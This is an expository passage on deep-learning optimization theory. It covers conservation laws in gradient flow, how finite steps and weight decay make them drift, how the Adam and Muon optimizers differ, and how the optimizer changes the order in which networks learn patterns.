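de Oliveira and colleagues give a two-weight example in which a conservation law survives a bounded activation function. They replace the output ab by bσ(a), where σ(z) = z/sqrt(1 + z^2) always lies between -1 and 1. With residual r = 1 - bσ(a), the flow is

da/dt = r b / (1 + a^2)^{3/2}, db/dt = r a / (1 + a^2)^{1/2}.

The quantity C = b^2 - (1 + a^2)^2 / 2 is constant, because both of its terms change at the rate 2rab/sqrt(1 + a^2). At the origin C is -1/2, so only trajectories on the two curves

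b = ± a sqrt(1 + a^2/2)

can reach the saddle there. Trajectories on the curve with the minus sign converge to it. This curve takes the place of the line b = -a in the linear example, and it too has zero volume.

The law also bounds the weights. If a went to infinity, b would too, and the output bσ(a) would grow without bound, which is impossible because the loss is falling. LaSalle's principle therefore applies. For each value of C, only two global minima are possible end points, so the weights converge to a single point. The nonlinear and linear networks behave the same way qualitatively, but from a = b = 0.5 the nonlinear network ends at about (1.087, 1.359) and the linear one at (1, 1).

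This law depends on the data, since the example has a single training input, x = 1. For an example with input x, the flow moves the weights in the ratio

da/db = b / (a(1 + a^2 x^2)).

When the inputs differ in size, the direction in which the weights move depends on which examples currently have the largest errors, so no quantity stays constant for every data set. In a linear network, the ratio of da/dt to db/dt is b/a for every input x.

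### Measuring the drift in trained networks

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) tested the conservation laws in a much larger network, the deep image classifier VGG-16. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, for 100 epochs, using SGD with η = 0.1 and batches of 256 images. They also derived formulas for how finite steps and weight decay break each law. Weight decay subtracts ηλ times the weights at each step, in addition to the gradient update, where λ is a small constant.

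Some of their networks used batch normalization, which rescales the input of each node to a fixed mean and variance. Multiplying the incoming weights w of such a node by a positive number then has no effect, so the flow conserves their norm. The gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of gradient descent therefore raises ||w||^2 by η^2 ||g||^2, while weight decay lowers it. Together they give

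d||w||^2/dt = -2λ ||w||^2 + η ||g||^2.

For the difference between the squared norms of two neighbouring layers, the last term becomes η(||g_1||^2 - ||g_2||^2), which can be positive or negative, as in linear networks with weight matrices.

The measured curves matched the formulas almost perfectly, both for the norms and for the column sums of the final layer. The gradient does not affect the column sums, which decay like e^{-λt}. With λ = 10^-4, they fall by about a third over the run's roughly 39,000 steps. With a momentum of 0.99, where each step reuses most of the previous one, the sums oscillated like a mass on a spring, as the formulas predicted.

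The numerical agreement is strong but covers a narrow set of quantities. The formulas for the norms use gradient sizes measured during training, so they do not predict the run. Only the column sums can be predicted from the initial weights and training settings alone.

*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) left open the question of approximate conservation under finite steps. *Transformative or Conservative?* answers it with a bound for SGD. If the batch gradients stay bounded on average, the expected drift in the conserved quantities after k steps of size η is at most a constant times kη^2. Halving the step size therefore halves the bound over a fixed training time kη. Marcotte and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, a residual image classifier, with CIFAR-10 images and step sizes from 0.001 to 0.005. They trained ten networks for each step size, and the drift grew in proportion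 to η^2. The runs lasted only 50 steps, at most 0.25 units of flow time, so they test the scaling early in training and not the total drift. A transformer trained on film reviews showed the same scaling for its query and key matrices, Q and K.

The edge of stability is another source of drift. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, calculate how the imbalance changes along the central flow, which averages out the oscillations. For two scalar weights, the imbalance always shrinks while the weights oscillate and stops changing when the oscillation stops. On the curve ab = 1, their formula gives a decay rate of 2σ^2, where σ^2 is the variance of the oscillation. The discrete rule, which multiplies the imbalance by 1 - η^2 r^2 at each step, gives the same rate. They derive a similar drift for two-layer ReLU networks,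 which holds as long as no node switches on or off for any example.

### Why Adam and Muon need their own theory

Practitioners rarely train large networks with plain SGD. For years the standard choice has been Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, updates each weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient has singular value decomposition U S V^T, Muon moves the weights along -U V^T, so all singular values of the step are equal.

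Neither rule becomes gradient flow as η goes to zero, because doubling the gradient does not double the step. Adam's running averages cover a fixed number of steps, which take up less and less training time as η shrinks. In the limit, with full batches, each weight moves at speed 1 against the sign of its gradient. The loss-decrease identity then has a different right-hand side for each method:

| Method in the limit of small steps | Rate at which the loss falls |
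|---|---|
| Gradient flow | sum of the squared gradient entries |
| Simplified Adam | sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries |
| Simplified Muon | sum of the singular values of all layers' gradients |

The loss is therefore still a Lyapunov function for all three. However, Adam's direction of motion jumps when a gradient entry passes through zero, and Muon's jumps when a singular value of the gradient does, so the version of LaSalle's principle used for gradient flow does not apply to them. The angle between the motion and the negative gradient stays at least a fixed amount below 90 degrees, as the generalized form of Łojasiewicz's theorem requires. That theorem does not rule out the weights going to infinity.

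The conserved imbalance excluded that possibility for gradient flow. Under the simplified Adam flow, Marcotte and colleagues found numerically that two-layer linear networks have no conservation laws, except with two scalar weights, where |a| - |b| is constant. Weights that start at (2, 0) then end at (2.414, 0.414), where the sharpness is 6, compared with 4.47 where gradient flow ends. Momentum also changes the laws. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) derives the laws for momentum dynamics, which depend on time and on the velocity of the weights and are generally fewer than for gradient flow.

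### The order of learning

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares how gradient descent and Muon learn patterns of different strengths. In a two-layer linear network with tiny, aligned initial weights, a simplified Muon flow makes each singular value of the weight product grow like t^2 until it reaches its target σ at time √σ. For the target Σ = diag(3, 1), the smaller singular value is learned at time 1 and the larger one at time 1.73. The trajectory passes through diag(1, 1) at time 1, whereas gradient flow passes near the saddle diag(3, 0). This Muon flow has no plateau, and its learning time does not depend on how small the initial weights are.

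They then tested this account on a convolutional network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each training image, in a position that indicated the digit, so the network could rely on either the digit's shape or the pixel. To find out which one it used, they tested it on images with no added pixel or with the pixel in the position for a different digit. The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained for ten epochs.

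With SGD, the network relied mainly on the shape for much of training, and the pixel gained influence later. With Muon, it used both from early on and ended up following the pixel more often than the shape. The accuracy curves resembled those of the singular values in the linear theory. The match is qualitative, because nobody can measure the strengths of the shape and the pixel the way they can measure singular values. Dragutinović and colleagues assumed strength curves like those of the linear theory and compared the predictions with accuracy by eye. The optimizers' settings also differed, with a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon and none mentioned for SGD.

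Brightening the pixel was a more informative test. If SGD learns the stronger pattern first, it should learn a bright enough pixel before the shape. After training with a faint pixel, SGD classified digits without the pixel better than Muon did, but after training with a bright one it did worse, so neither order of learning is better for every data set.

The order can also affect whether a network finds structure that different tasks share. In one experiment, a network without activation functions translated from seven input formats to seven output formats through a shared hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairs. The network trained with SGD also handled the other 35, and its hidden layer had approximate rank 4, the rank of the underlying task. The network trained with simplified Muon fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on the rest.

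A small transformer gave a similar result. It had two attention layers with two heads each, and learned to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of a fixed size. Training included jumps of 1, 2, 3, -1 and -3. After 40,000 steps, the SGD-trained network handled the unseen jump of -2 almost as well as the jump of 2, but the Muon-trained network did poorly on -2. The result held with three or four heads per layer and with -1 as the unseen jump.

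SGD's advantage disappeared in several versions closer to practical transformers. With a cross-entropy loss, layer normalization, or fully connected layers between the attention layers, SGD also failed on the unseen jump. Smaller attention heads removed the advantage too. The experiment therefore shows that the optimizer can change what a transformer learns, but it is weak evidence that SGD would generalize better in a large language model.

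Dragutinović and colleagues also tried to restore the staged order in other ways. Presenting the jumps one after another during training with Muon did not help. Networks trained with Adam or its variant AdamW had also failed on the unseen jump. When AdamW instead updated the weights head by head, and the query and key matrices row by row, the network learned the jump, although success varied greatly with the step size. This supports the idea that the order in which weights grow, and not only the order of the data, affects what the network learns.
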